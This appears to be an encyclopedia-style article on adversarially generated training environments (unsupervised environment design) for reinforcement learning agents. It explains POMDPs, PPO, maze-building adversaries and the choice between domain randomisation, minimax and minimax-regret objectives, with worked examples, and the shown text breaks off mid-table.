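# Adversarially Generated Training Environments for Reinforcement Learning Agents

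## Background: agents, partial observation and training environments

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, improves at a task by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Training usually takes place in simulation, so someone has to decide what the simulated world contains, such as where the walls stand or how slippery the floor is. In adversarial environment generation, a second process, the adversary, makes part of that decision. It chooses or builds new environments throughout training according to how the agent is doing. Most researchers call the field unsupervised environment design. Its aim is to produce an agent that can cope with environments it wasn't trained on.

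A common test case is a simulated robot that must find a goal in a maze while seeing only a few squares ahead. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) uses a grid of 15 by 15 squares with a wall around the edge, which leaves 169 squares for the robot, the goal and up to 50 wall blocks. The robot sees a patch of 5 by 5 squares and knows which of the four directions it is facing.

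### Agents, rewards and policies

At every time step the environment is in some state. In the maze, the state is the position of every block, the goal and the robot, plus the robot's direction. The robot takes an action (turning or stepping forward), the state changes, and the robot receives a reward. An episode lasts from the start until the robot reaches the goal or runs out of time. Dennis and colleagues' robot receives no reward until it reaches the goal, and then receives $1 - 0.9\,M/T$, where $M$ is the step on which it arrived and $T$ is the number of steps allowed.

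The agent's task is to maximise its return, the discounted sum of rewards in an episode:

$$G = \sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.995$, the value in the maze experiments, and 250 steps allowed, a robot that arrives on step 50 earns a reward of 0.82 and a return of about 0.64. One that arrives on step 200 earns a reward of 0.28 and a return of about 0.10, so the robot has an incentive to arrive quickly.

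A policy, written $\pi$, gives the probability of each action in each situation. Its value function $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the return the agent can expect if it starts from state $s$ and follows $\pi$. For example, a square ten steps from the goal has a high value under a policy that takes a direct route, but a much lower value under one that wanders. The advantage of an action is the expected return after taking it minus the value of the state. It measures how much better the action is than what the policy does there on average.

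In the methods described here the policy is a neural network, and training means changing its weights. Policy-gradient methods do this directly. The agent plays a batch of episodes, a second network estimates the value function, and from the two comes an estimate $\hat{A}_t$ of the advantage of every action taken. The weights then move in the direction

$$\hat{g} = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, \hat{A}_t\right]$$

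which makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The average runs over the episodes in the batch and nothing else, a detail that matters a great deal once one asks which environments the batch came from.

The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed to get several updates out of each batch. Repeated updates on the same data with the plain gradient often change the policy so much that they wreck it. PPO therefore takes, for each recorded action, the ratio $\rho_t$ of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the policy that collected the data, and maximises

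$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right]$$

with $\epsilon$ at, for example, 0.2. Once a good action has become 20 per cent more likely than it was, or a bad one 20 per cent less likely, pushing further gains nothing. As *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the clipping approximates an explicit limit on how far the policy may move, without the expensive second-order calculations that earlier methods needed. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best run 1, Schulman and colleagues measured 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 without any limit (one task on which the unlimited version did disastrously pulled that average below zero).

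### Partial observation and the need for memory

So far the policy has had the whole state to work with. The robot in the maze does not. The standard model for its situation is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which goes back to work by Karl Johan Åström in 1965. It has these parts:

| Part | Meaning | In the maze |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathcal{S}$ | the set of states | every layout of blocks, goal and robot |
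| $\mathcal{A}$ | the set of actions | turning, stepping forward |
| $P(s' \mid s, a)$ | the chance of moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$ | a step into a free square succeeds; a step into a wall does nothing |
| $R$ | the reward function | a payment on reaching the goal |
| $\Omega$ | the set of observations | every possible 5 by 5 view, with a direction |
| $O(o \mid s)$ | the chance of observation $o$ in state $s$ | the view from where the robot stands |
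| $\gamma$ | the discount factor | 0.995 |

"Markov" means that the current state and action determine the probabilities of what comes next, regardless of what happened before. If the agent sees the state itself, the model is a plain Markov decision process (MDP), and there is always an optimal policy that needs no memory. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), a policy in its most general form depends on the entire history of observations and actions (Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov, 2021, *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs*).

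Suppose the robot in the maze comes to a junction, goes left, meets a dead end and walks back. If it then faces the same direction as when it first arrived, its view of the junction may be exactly the same as before. A policy that depends only on the current view must give "left" the same probability on both visits, so the robot either walks into the same dead end again or relies on chance to avoid it. The classic laboratory version of this problem is the T-maze, where the agent learns at the start of a hallway whether the reward lies up or down at the fork at the far end. It has to remember this until it reaches the fork, because otherwise it can only guess which way to turn.

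The standard way to handle partial observation is to keep a belief, a probability for every state the agent might be in, and update it with each observation. Exact updating requires the agent to know the environment's dynamics, and it takes too much computation in all but the simplest cases. In practice, researchers let a neural network learn what to remember. A recurrent network stores its memory as a list of numbers, and at each step it computes a new memory from the old one and the latest observation and action. The most common kind is the long short-term memory network, or LSTM. Dennis and colleagues gave their robot an LSTM with 256 units, between a layer that processes the view and the layers that output action probabilities.

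Earlier studies had often reported that recurrent agents did poorly next to methods built for particular kinds of POMDP. Ni and colleagues traced much of that to implementation choices, such as making the policy and the value estimate share one recurrent network. With better choices, plain recurrent agents learned faster and reached higher final performance than the specialised methods in 18 of 21 environments. Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, tested agents on a task close to the robot example, using mazes with random start and goal positions and a view of only 3 by 2 squares. Agents with memory did better than agents that used the current view alone, but worse than agents that received more of the state. All the memory methods they tried failed on a third, harder maze, and they left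 it out of the benchmark.

Tao and colleagues also warn that a gain from adding memory does not prove that the task required memory. On simulated walking tasks with some of the sensor readings removed, recurrent agents often did better than memoryless agents that had all the readings, so the recurrent network was evidently helping in some way other than filling in missing information. *Reinforcement Learning with Complex (valued) Memories* (2026) lists two limitations of recurrent networks: they process a sequence one step at a time, which rules out parallel computation along it, and they must fit everything they retain into a memory of fixed size. Transformers, the main alternative, process a fixed window of past inputs.

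Memory also lets an agent use its history to infer which environment it is in, and this may be the most important use of memory in adversarial environments. A robot whose first two steps both slide too far can infer that the floor is slippery and move more carefully for the rest of the episode, even though its observations never include the friction. Ni and colleagues make this argument for robust reinforcement learning, the study of policies that perform well in the worst case. Most earlier work in that field treated the problem as fully observed, so it did not use the history to identify hidden conditions during an episode.

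### Why the choice of training environments matters

A policy-gradient update averages over the episodes the agent has played. A situation that occurs in one episode in ten thousand therefore changes the weights very little, even if it is important later.

The simplest way to supply a variety of mazes is to scatter the blocks at random, a form of domain randomisation. But random scattering almost never makes a corridor. A corridor five squares long needs five open squares in a row and a block on each of the ten squares along its two sides. If 50 of the grid's 169 squares are blocked at random, the chance that such a corridor forms at a given place away from the outer wall is less than one in a million. The grid has 198 such places, so fewer than one random layout in 8,000 contains one. A proper maze consists of many corridors joined together. A robot trained on scattered blocks learns to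 head roughly straight and step around obstacles, but has no need to learn to follow a passage that leads away from the goal before it leads back.

Dennis and colleagues observed this failure in 2020. They trained agents on random layouts and then tested them, without further training, on layouts the agents had never seen. The agents did well when the new layouts had more or fewer scattered blocks than the training ones. They succeeded in none of their trials on Labyrinth and Maze, two mazes that a person had designed to be hard. Agents whose training layouts came from an adversary reached the goal in 40 per cent of trials on Labyrinth and 18 per cent on Maze. These figures are rough, because they come from ten trials for each of five training runs.

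Jiang's (2023) doctoral thesis on these methods, *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*, calls domain randomisation an often strong baseline, so these results should not be generalised to all random environments. Jiang argues that the weakness of domain randomisation is that arbitrary details of the generating program determine how often each kind of environment appears, and the cases most useful for learning may hardly ever come up. His car-racing experiments show the same problem outside mazes, since randomly generated tracks have few of the sharp turns that are common on real circuits.

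### Games between two players

If an adversary picks the environments and the agent responds, the two are playing a game, and the field's theory takes its main ideas from game theory. A game is zero-sum if whatever one player gains, the other loses.

Suppose the maze has a single fork, with a short branch on the left and a long one on the right, and the robot has time to search only one of them. Before the robot sets off, the adversary hides the goal at the end of one branch. The table gives the robot's payoff, and the adversary's payoff is the negative of this.

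| | Goal on the left | Goal on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Robot searches left | 0.9 | 0 |
| Robot searches right | 0 | 0.3 |

A best response is a strategy that does as well as possible against a given strategy of the opponent. If the robot always searches left, the adversary's best response is to hide the goal on the right. The robot's best response is then to search right, but the adversary responds by moving the goal to the left and the robot goes back to searching left, so no fixed pair of choices is stable.

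A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which each is a best response to the other, and here it requires both players to randomise. If the robot searches left with probability $p$, it expects $0.9p$ when the goal is on the left and $0.3(1-p)$ when it is on the right. These are equal at $p = 1/4$, where the robot expects 0.225 wherever the goal is. By the same calculation, the adversary hides the goal on the left a quarter of the time. The robot seldom searches left, even though finding the goal there brings three times the return, because if it went left more often, the adversary would hide the goal on the right more often and the robot would end up with less than 0.225.

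The equilibrium is attractive because the randomising robot is guaranteed an expected 0.225 against any adversary, while a robot that always picks the same branch is guaranteed nothing. By the minimax theorem, every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many options has at least one equilibrium if the players can randomise. Jiang notes that the equilibria are also interchangeable, so a player loses nothing by playing its part of one while the opponent plays its part of another.

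The game can be extended from two branches and two hiding places to all the policies a network can represent and all the mazes an adversary can build. An agent at equilibrium would then have a guarantee over every maze in that space. Dennis and colleagues proved a result of this kind, with the payoff measured in regret, the gap between the agent's return and the best return achievable. The proof assumes that the players have reached an equilibrium but does not show that training gets them there, and Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that learning with several agents may not converge. In the fork example, two learners that keep switching to their best responses will cycle through the four cells of the table forever.

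### Origins

This work combines two older lines of research, robust control and automatic curricula. In robust control, engineers design a controller for the worst disturbance it might face. In the early 2000s researchers applied this idea to Markov decision processes with uncertain dynamics and to reinforcement learning, and by 2017 Lerrel Pinto and colleagues were training robots against learned adversaries. An automatic curriculum is a sequence of tasks that adjusts to the learner. In asymmetric self-play, also from 2017, one agent looks for the simplest task that a second agent cannot yet complete, and in 2019 the Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET) generated increasingly difficult terrain for a two-legged walker. In 2020 Dennis and colleagues described both as one problem, which they named unsupervised environment design. A developer supplies an environment with some features left open,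 formally an underspecified POMDP, and an algorithm decides how to fill them in for the current agent. They connected this problem to decision theorists' debate, begun in the early 1950s, about how to choose when one cannot assign probabilities to the possible states of the world.

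## Defining what the adversary may change and what the agent observes

Before an adversary can build anything, the designer has to decide which features of the environment to leave open. Dennis and colleagues wrote that decision into the definition of the problem by adding one element to the POMDP. Their underspecified POMDP, or UPOMDP, is the tuple

$$\mathcal{M} = \langle A, O, \Theta, S, \mathcal{T}, \mathcal{I}, \mathcal{R}, \gamma \rangle$$

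The actions $A$, observations $O$, states $S$, reward function $\mathcal{R}$ and discount factor $\gamma$ are those of an ordinary POMDP, and the function $\mathcal{I}: S \to O$ gives the agent's observation in each state. The addition is $\Theta$, the set of values that the free parameters can take. A particular value $\theta$ is an extra input to the transition function,

$$\mathcal{T}: S \times A \times \Theta \to \Delta(S)$$

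where $\Delta(S)$ is the set of probability distributions over states. The same step from the same square can therefore lead to different places under different values of $\theta$. Fixing $\theta$ leaves an ordinary POMDP, $\mathcal{M}_\theta$, which researchers call a level.

### Where the free parameters enter the model

Dennis and colleagues let $\theta$ take a new value at every time step, so a complete setting is a sequence of values. In their example, extra forces act on a simulated robot from moment to moment. Later papers adapted the definition to their own problems. In *TRACED* (Cho, Im and colleagues, 2025), $\theta$ also determines the starting state. *Towards Agent-Based Test Support Systems* (Ogbodo, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) trains an agent to position vibration sensors on a steel structure, with a reward that depends on $\theta$. *Unsupervised Partner Design Enables Robust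 Ad-hoc Teamwork* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2025) uses a version with several agents that share one reward.

| | When $\theta$ can change | What $\theta$ affects |
|---|---|---|
| Dennis and colleagues | at every time step | transitions |
| Cho and colleagues | between levels | starting state, transitions |
| Ogbodo and colleagues | between episodes | transitions, reward |
| Ruhdorfer and colleagues | between levels | transitions, for several agents |

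The right-hand column matters less than it seems to. In the maze, the robot's view shows blocks and is a function of the state, so the blocks must be part of the state, and $\theta$ must fix the starting state even if the tuple doesn't include one. More generally, one can store $\theta$ in the state as a component that stays constant during the episode, so that observations and rewards can depend on it too. For example, the unknown angle of a mounted camera is a free parameter that changes only what the agent sees. The middle column matters because it determines how much the agent can learn about the rest of an episode from its beginning.

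### How an episode unfolds

With $\theta$ fixed for the episode, sampling goes in this order:

1. The adversary draws $\theta$ from a distribution $\Lambda(\pi)$, which may depend on the agent's current policy $\pi$. In domain randomisation it doesn't.
2. The simulator draws a starting state $s_0$ from $P_0(\theta)$.
3. The agent receives an observation $o_t$, which depends on the state $s_t$.
4. The agent draws an action $a_t$ from $\pi(a_t \mid o_0, a_0, \ldots, o_t)$, that is, on the basis of its history.
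5. The simulator pays the reward and draws the next state from $P_T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, \theta)$. Steps 3 to 5 then repeat until the episode ends.

The probability of a whole episode is the product of these draws:

$$\Lambda(\theta \mid \pi)\, P_0(s_0 \mid \theta) \prod_t \mathcal{I}(o_t \mid s_t)\, \pi(a_t \mid o_0, a_0, \ldots, o_t)\, P_T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, \theta)$$

Here $\mathcal{I}$ is a probability, as in the version by Cho and colleagues, which allows noisy observations. The policy $\pi$ does not take $\theta$ as an input, so the agent knows only what it has inferred about the level from its history.

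### The maze as an example

In the maze experiments of Dennis and colleagues, the adversary is a neural network that also learns by reinforcement learning, and each maze it builds is one episode. It has 169 actions, one for each free square. Its first action places the robot, its second the goal, and each of the next 50 a block. Placing a block on an occupied square has no effect, so the adversary can build a sparser maze by choosing occupied squares. At every step it observes the whole grid as built so far, the step number, and a vector of 50 random numbers that stays fixed while it builds one maze and lets it vary its mazes between episodes. All 52 placements happen before the robot moves, so $\theta$ is constant throughout the robot's episode even though the adversary sets it piece by piece. The robot observes only its window of 5 by 5 squares.

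The number of possible levels is easy to work out. The robot can start on any of 169 squares and the goal can go on any of the other 168, which leaves 167 squares for up to 50 blocks:

$$169 \times 168 \times \sum_{k=0}^{50} \binom{167}{k} \approx 6 \times 10^{47}$$

A training run of a billion different levels would cover only about one in $6 \times 10^{38}$ of the possible levels, even without counting the different directions the robot could face at the start. Which levels the agent trains on therefore depends almost entirely on how the adversary chooses them.

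It also depends on how the adversary's actions translate into a level. Dennis and colleagues tried another scheme, in which the adversary moves through the grid square by square, from top to bottom, and places the robot, the goal, a block or nothing at each one. Placing the robot or the goal a second time moves it. Here the mazes that agents solved had an average path length of about 2, against about 15 with the scheme described above. They attributed the difference to the untrained adversary, which acts more or less at random and so builds more impossible mazes under this scheme, and those mazes provide no learning signal.

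This explanation is somewhat doubtful, because a uniformly random adversary would block about 42 squares under the scanning scheme and about 43 under the other, so the mazes should be about equally obstructed. Another possible explanation is that a scanning adversary keeps moving the robot and the goal as it scans, and usually leaves both in the bottom row, a few squares apart. It would have to learn to stop doing that before it could make a long path. Whichever explanation is right, a designer should look at what a random adversary produces before training an adversary, and Dennis and colleagues give much the same advice.

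### A hidden parameter turns a visible world into a partially observed one

Suppose the robot can see the entire maze and only the floor's friction is hidden. Half of the levels are icy, and on these each step slides too far with probability 0.8. The other half are dry, and the probability is 0.1. Before its first step, the robot should expect to slide with probability 0.45. If it slides, the probability that it is on ice rises to 8/9, and the probability that its next step also slides is 0.72.

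So the robot can stand on the same square, with the same complete view of the maze, and face different odds depending on what happened earlier. Its observation is therefore not a Markov state. The full state is the pair $(\theta, s)$, and the robot observes only $s$, which makes the problem a POMDP. The calculation also relies on half of the levels being icy, so an adversary that generates icy levels more often than they occur in reality will teach the robot to draw the wrong conclusion about the floor. And if the robot has to commit to a course of action before friction affects anything it sees, memory can't help, and it needs a single behaviour for both floors.

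Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) showed in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that partial observability also arises when nobody has hidden anything on purpose. An agent trained on a limited set of levels doesn't know how the environment behaves on the others. They described its situation as an epistemic POMDP ("epistemic" because the uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge). Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the agent's training experience and $P(\mathcal{M} \mid \mathcal{D})$ the probability, given that experience, that the true environment is the fully observed decision process $\mathcal{M}$. Each episode begins with a draw of $\mathcal{M}$ from this distribution, and $\mathcal{M}$ stays the same until the episode ends. The state is the pair $(\mathcal{M}, s)$, but the agent observes only $s$. If the true environment is drawn from the prior used to compute $P(\mathcal{M} \mid \mathcal{D})$,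 a policy's expected return in the epistemic POMDP equals its expected return in testing.

The paper's example is a robotic zookeeper that must find the otters in a zoo it has never visited. It can look through the windows of every enclosure, which works 95 per cent of the time in any zoo, or it can read a map. Ordinary training favours the map, because the robot can learn to read every training zoo's map perfectly. A new zoo's map is just as complete, but the robot may misread it. If it does so more than 5 per cent of the time, it would have done better to use the windows.

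Ghosh and colleagues also ran an experiment in which an agent guesses the label of a picture, losing a point for each wrong guess, until it is right. A standard algorithm, the deep Q-network, learned to give one fixed answer per picture, so on a new picture it was either right at once or repeated the same mistake until time ran out. Suppose the agent's experience makes one label 80 per cent likely and another 20 per cent. An agent that remembers its guesses can try the likelier label and then the other, and makes 0.2 wrong guesses on average. An agent without memory that always gives the likelier label is wrong forever in one case out of five, so the best agent without memory randomises. It guesses each label in proportion to the square root of its probability, according to the paper's formula. Here it guesses the likelier label two times in three and the other one time in three, and averages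 0.8 wrong guesses.

Ghosh and colleagues' practical method, LEEP, trains four policies on overlapping samples of the training levels and penalises each for departing from a combination of all four. They call four policies a crude approximation to the full range of possibilities. They tested LEEP on four video games, chosen because earlier work had found large gaps between training and test performance in them. After training on 200 levels per game, LEEP beat PPO on unseen levels in three games and matched it in the fourth. With only 50 levels of a maze game, PPO's test return fell during training and ended below that of its initial random policy, while LEEP's did not.

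An adversary that keeps supplying new levels reduces this kind of ignorance. But it doesn't draw its levels from a prior, so Ghosh and colleagues' equality between performance in the POMDP and performance in testing does not apply to those levels.

### Whether the adversary commits or reacts

The friction example assumed that the floor stays the same for the whole episode. Research on robust POMDPs examines this kind of assumption. In these models, transition probabilities are known only to lie within some set, and an opponent called nature picks them to hurt the agent. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) compares a nature that must commit to its choice at the start with one that may choose again at every step. In the paper's delivery drone example, a dented rotor blade makes the drone drift with an unknown but constant probability, while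 wind keeps changing. A town that moves its drone monitors around for a while before fixing their positions is an intermediate case.

In many fully observed problems, it makes no difference which of the two natures the agent faces. Iyengar proved this in 2005 for problems where nature's choice for one state-action pair doesn't restrict its choices for the others. The agent then has an optimal policy that uses no memory, so nature gains nothing by changing its choices over time.

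Under partial observation the agent does need memory, and nature can exploit this if it can choose again. Bovy and colleagues constructed a small example, meant only to prove that a gap can exist, in which the agent can secure an expected reward of 66⅔ if nature commits and 65½ if it doesn't. The friction case shows why the gap arises. Two slides are good evidence about the third step on a floor that stays the same, but much weaker evidence if the adversary can change the floor at any time. A robot trained against such an adversary has little reason to learn to test the floor at all.

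The order of moves can matter far more. In another of their examples, the agent secures 150 if nature chooses without seeing the agent's current action, and 30 if nature sees it first. A simple game gives the same numbers. Action $a$ wins 300 with probability $p$, action $b$ wins 300 with probability $1-p$, and nature sets $p$ anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9. An agent that picks each action half the time expects 150 whatever $p$ is. If nature sees the action first, it sets $p$ to 0.1 when the agent picks $a$ and to 0.9 when the agent picks $b$, so the agent expects 30 with either action.

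The designer should therefore give the adversary the same freedom that the real source of uncertainty has. The adversary should choose layouts, body dimensions and part wear before each episode and keep them fixed. It should be able to vary gusts of wind during the episode, though real gusts aren't timed to hit a drone when it is most vulnerable.

Dennis and colleagues used a restricted adversary of this kind in an experiment with a one-legged hopping robot. The adversary applies extra torques to the joints at every step but observes only the time, so it can't respond to what the robot is doing. Their method compares two agents on the same level, and the restriction also keeps that comparison fair because both agents receive the same torques. A reactive adversary would have applied different torques to each agent once their movements diverged.

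Bovy and colleagues also proved that a game of this type has a Nash equilibrium if it lasts a fixed number of steps. It is an open problem whether discounted games that never end also have one.

### What to leave open

Layouts are the most common choice, partly because they offer variety and partly because anyone can see what the adversary is doing by looking at a generated maze. Physical parameters such as mass and friction are fewer, and engineers can often measure their ranges. Ogbodo and colleagues list damage to the structure, its geometry, how it is held in place and the range of vibration frequencies under test. Applied forces can stand in for unmodelled disturbances, but the designer has to limit the forces. Dennis and colleagues capped the torques at a fraction of the robot's own strength and raised that fraction from 0.1 to 1 during training.

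The task can also be a free parameter. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (Furelos-Blanco, Pert et al., 2025) generates instructions together with the grid levels where an agent has to carry them out. The paper represents each instruction as a reward machine, a small diagram of states in which certain events trigger a move from one state to the next. For "go to a ball, then go to a red square", the machine has a starting state, a state for having reached the ball, and a final state that gives a reward of 1. The designer deliberately reveals this free parameter by giving the agent the machine as an input, because the agent can't infer its task from walls and doors.

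Most combinations of a random instruction and a random level are impossible, such as an instruction to open a red door in a level with no doors. When Furelos-Blanco and colleagues trained an agent on random combinations, it solved almost none of the problems they sampled for testing. Agents did far better when training concentrated on combinations where they still had room to improve. One version of this training also edited promising combinations by moving objects, changing steps of the instruction, or turning a half-completed attempt into a new problem that ends or begins at the point reached. Agents trained with these edits learned faster early on and did better on the hardest of the sampled problems. The method worked even when every problem started as a single room with one object and a one-step instruction, so all the complexity came from the edits.

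Other players can also vary. Ruhdorfer and colleagues work with Overcooked, a game in which two cooks must cooperate in a cramped kitchen, and they want an agent that can work with strangers. They generate training partners by mixing the agent's own policy with random behaviour:

$$\pi_{\text{partner}} = \epsilon\, \pi_{\text{random}} + (1-\epsilon)\, \pi_{\text{agent}}$$

When $\epsilon$ is 0, the partner is a copy of the agent. When it is 1, the partner acts at random, sometimes with a lasting preference for certain actions. The method draws many values of $\epsilon$, plays ten trial episodes with each partner, and trains the agent with the partners whose results varied most. The resulting agents averaged a return of 94.4 with unfamiliar partners in five kitchens, compared with 76.8 for agents trained with a fixed $\epsilon$ and 67.8 for the better of two methods that train against a ready-made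 population of partners. In a study with twelve people, the agents scored higher than the alternatives, and participants rated them better teammates.

Most of the gain seems to come from the wider range of partners. When Ruhdorfer and colleagues kept the generator but chose partners from it at random, the average was still 90.0. The difference from 94.4 is smaller than either figure's standard deviation.

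They then varied the kitchen as well as the partner, on a 5 by 5 grid. Choosing the two jointly gave an average return of 58.9, and choosing both at random gave 49.9. Selecting kitchens adaptively while keeping $\epsilon$ fixed at 0.5 gave only 44.0, so in this experiment adaptive kitchen selection did not make up for the narrow range of partners. The joint version scores each combination of kitchen and partner by the variance of the returns divided by the square of their mean. If an episode either succeeds completely or fails, with success probability $p$, that score is $(1-p)/p$, so it favours combinations that rarely succeed over those that succeed half the time.

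Competitive games offer a similar reason to choose the level and opponent together. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) estimated an agent's regret against each of a set of opponents on random levels of a laser-tag game and a racing game. The combination with the highest regret can differ from the pairing of the level and opponent that are each hardest on average.

### How large the space should be, and which levels to exclude

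Each additional free parameter makes the space more likely to include the situations the agent will meet later, but it also tends to increase the share of useless levels. Ruhdorfer and colleagues' weakest baseline, at 23.9, trains an agent with copies of itself on random kitchens. They note that this approach has done very well elsewhere, when the level generator stayed close to the test layouts. A narrow space can be the better choice when the designer knows where the agent will be used.

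Whether to screen out unsolvable levels depends on how much computation the check takes. In the plain maze, a shortest-path search over 169 squares shows almost instantly whether a level can be solved. Checking is much harder in the problems of Furelos-Blanco and colleagues. They can restrict instructions to objects that are present in the level, but the key to a locked door may still lie somewhere the agent can't reach, and ruling that out may mean solving the whole problem. Testing each level on the current agent isn't a reliable check either, because the agent may fail only because the level is hard. If a reliable check takes too much computation, the designer has to find a reward that discourages the adversary from generating unsolvable levels.

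### Environments outside the parameter space

If the parameter space $\Theta$ leaves out the environment in which the agent will work, no choice of adversary can make up for the omission. Two policies can behave identically in every situation that can arise in $\Theta$ but differently in some environment outside it. They have the same return and regret on every level, so no adversary or training objective can distinguish between them. If training happens to produce the policy that works outside $\Theta$, it is because of how the neural network generalises.

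The network sometimes generalises well to levels the adversary cannot build. For example, a maze without loops that fills the 13 by 13 interior with one-square corridors, in the usual pattern, needs 72 blocks, and the adversary may place only 50. Every 5 by 5 view inside such a maze could also occur in a permitted level, however, so a robot that has learned to follow corridors has a fair chance there. Training with an adversary that can only place blocks does not prepare the robot for locked doors, because the robot never has a reason to pick up a key. To prepare it, the designer has to add doors and keys to $\Theta$, or use a much broader space such as environments written as program code, and then deal with a larger number of unsolvable levels.

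## Choosing what the adversary is rewarded for

Once the designer has settled the free parameters, the adversary's reward determines which levels the agent trains on. Most of the literature compares three rewards: a constant, the negative of the agent's return, and the agent's regret. Write $U_\theta(\pi)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ on level $\theta$. In this notation, regret is

$$\text{Regret}_\theta(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} U_\theta(\pi') - U_\theta(\pi)$$

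Dennis and colleagues pointed out that if training reaches an equilibrium, each reward leads to a different policy, and each policy follows a known rule from decision theory for choosing without probabilities.

| Adversary's reward on $\theta$ | Resulting policy | Decision rule |
|---|---|---|
| a constant (domain randomisation) | $\arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\left[U_\theta(\pi)\right]$, with $\theta$ from a fixed distribution | Laplace's principle of insufficient reason |
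| $-U_\theta(\pi)$ (minimax adversary) | $\arg\max_\pi \min_\theta U_\theta(\pi)$ | Wald's maximin |
| $\text{Regret}_\theta(\pi)$ | $\arg\min_\pi \max_\theta \text{Regret}_\theta(\pi)$ | Savage's minimax regret |

Wald's rule picks the option whose worst outcome is best. Savage's rule picks the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best achievable outcome is smallest. Laplace's rule treats the possible states as equally likely and picks the option with the best average outcome. Domain randomisation counts as a case of adversarial design because, as *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) notes, it is the result when the adversary gets the same reward for every level.

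Other rules would fit the framework too. Dennis and colleagues proved that, with finitely many levels and deterministic policies, one can express almost any sensible ranking of policies as expected return on a distribution of levels that depends on the policy. The main requirement is that a policy never ranks above another if its best outcome is worse than the other's worst outcome.

### A worked example

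Suppose there are three levels, an easy one (E), a hard one (H) and an unsolvable one (U), and the agent must choose between two policies.

| | E | H | U | Lowest return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Policy B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

Suppose also that a random generator produces E 95 per cent of the time, H 1 per cent and U 4 per cent. Policy A then averages 0.95 and policy B averages 0.863, so domain randomisation leads to A, which never solves the hard level. A scores higher than B whenever easy levels are more than eight times as common as hard ones, regardless of how often U comes up.

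Under Laplace's rule, those frequencies depend on whether the designer treats individual layouts or kinds of level as equally likely. If all layouts are equally likely and 95 in 100 are easy, A has the higher average. If the three kinds of level are equally likely, B has the higher average, at 0.57 to A's 0.33.

A minimax adversary can hold both policies to a return of 0 by always choosing U. The minimax rule therefore ranks A and B equally, even though B scores only 0.1 lower than A on the easy level and 0.8 higher on the hard one. An agent trained against this adversary also can't learn, because it gets 0 whatever it does.

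Under minimax regret, the unsolvable level does not affect the choice, because the best achievable return there is also 0. A's largest regret is 0.8, on H, and B's is 0.1, on E, so B is the minimax regret choice.

If the agent can randomise in this last game, it does slightly better by playing A one time in nine, which lowers its largest regret to 0.089. At equilibrium, the adversary chooses E eight times in nine, H one time in nine, and never U. An adversary that maximises regret may therefore mostly choose easy levels, rather than the hardest solvable one, if the agent keeps incurring a little regret on them.

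### When minimax regret guarantees success

The strongest argument for regret is a theorem that Dennis and colleagues proved in 2020. If a task has a clear enough line between success and failure, minimax regret picks a policy that succeeds on every level where success is possible. The theorem has these conditions:

- Every achievable return is either a success, between $S_{\min}$ and $S_{\max}$, or a failure, between $F_{\min}$ and $F_{\max}$, with $F_{\max} < S_{\min}$.
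- The spread within each class is smaller than the gap between them, so that $S_{\max} - S_{\min}$ and $F_{\max} - F_{\min}$ are both less than $S_{\min} - F_{\max}$.
- A single policy exists that succeeds on every level where any policy can.

To prove this, let $C$ be the gap. Where the policy in the third condition succeeds, it falls short of the best success by at most $S_{\max} - S_{\min}$. Where no policy can succeed, it falls short of the best failure by at most $F_{\max} - F_{\min}$. Both differences are less than $C$, so its regret is below $C$ on every level. A policy that fails on a solvable level has regret of at least $C$ there, so its maximum regret is higher and it cannot be a minimax regret policy.

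The other two rules have no such property, and Dennis and colleagues gave a small counterexample for each. In the first, one policy returns 0 on both of two levels, while another returns 100 on one and −1 on the other. Maximin picks the policy that fails on both levels, because its worst return is 0 rather than −1. In the second, a safe policy returns 75 on all five levels, while each of five rivals returns 0 on a different level and 100 on the other four. Each rival averages 80 when the levels are equally frequent, so domain randomisation picks one of them, even though it fails on one level in five. Changing the frequencies doesn't help, because some rival always averages at least 80.

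The theorem does not cover policies that randomise. In the worked example, the mixture that plays A one time in nine has the lowest possible regret, but it fails on the hard level one time in nine. Its expected return there is 0.71, which is neither a success (0.8 to 1) nor a failure (0), so it breaks the first condition.

The second condition is easy to break without noticing. The maze reward of Dennis and colleagues, $1 - 0.9\,M/T$ for arriving on step $M$ of $T$, breaks it. Successes earn anything from 0.1 to almost 1, a spread of 0.9, while the gap between the slowest success and a failure is only 0.1. Suppose the goal lies 20 steps away behind a door that the robot can't see from its starting point. If the door is locked, the robot needs a key, and fetching the key first means arriving on step 220 of 250. A robot that walks to the door, finds it locked and goes back for the key would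 need 260 steps. Leaving out the discount, the rewards are:

| | Door open | Door locked | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the goal | 0.928 | 0 | 0.208 |
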